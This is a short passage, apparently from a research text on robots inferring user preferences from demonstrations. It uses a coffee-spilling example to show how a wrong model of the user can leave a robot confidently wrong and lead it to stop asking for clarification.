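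The robot's confidence can be trusted only if its model of the user is right. Trinh and colleagues compare each demonstrated action with every available action, and this assumption makes a robot conclude that the coffee user wants to spill. Using generated alternatives instead would not make the check safe. With alternatives that keep 0 and 0.1, a robot that requires 95% confidence would stop asking after three demonstrations. With alternatives that keep 0.4 and 0.5, it would also stop after three, but it would be 98% confident that the user wants the coffee spilled.
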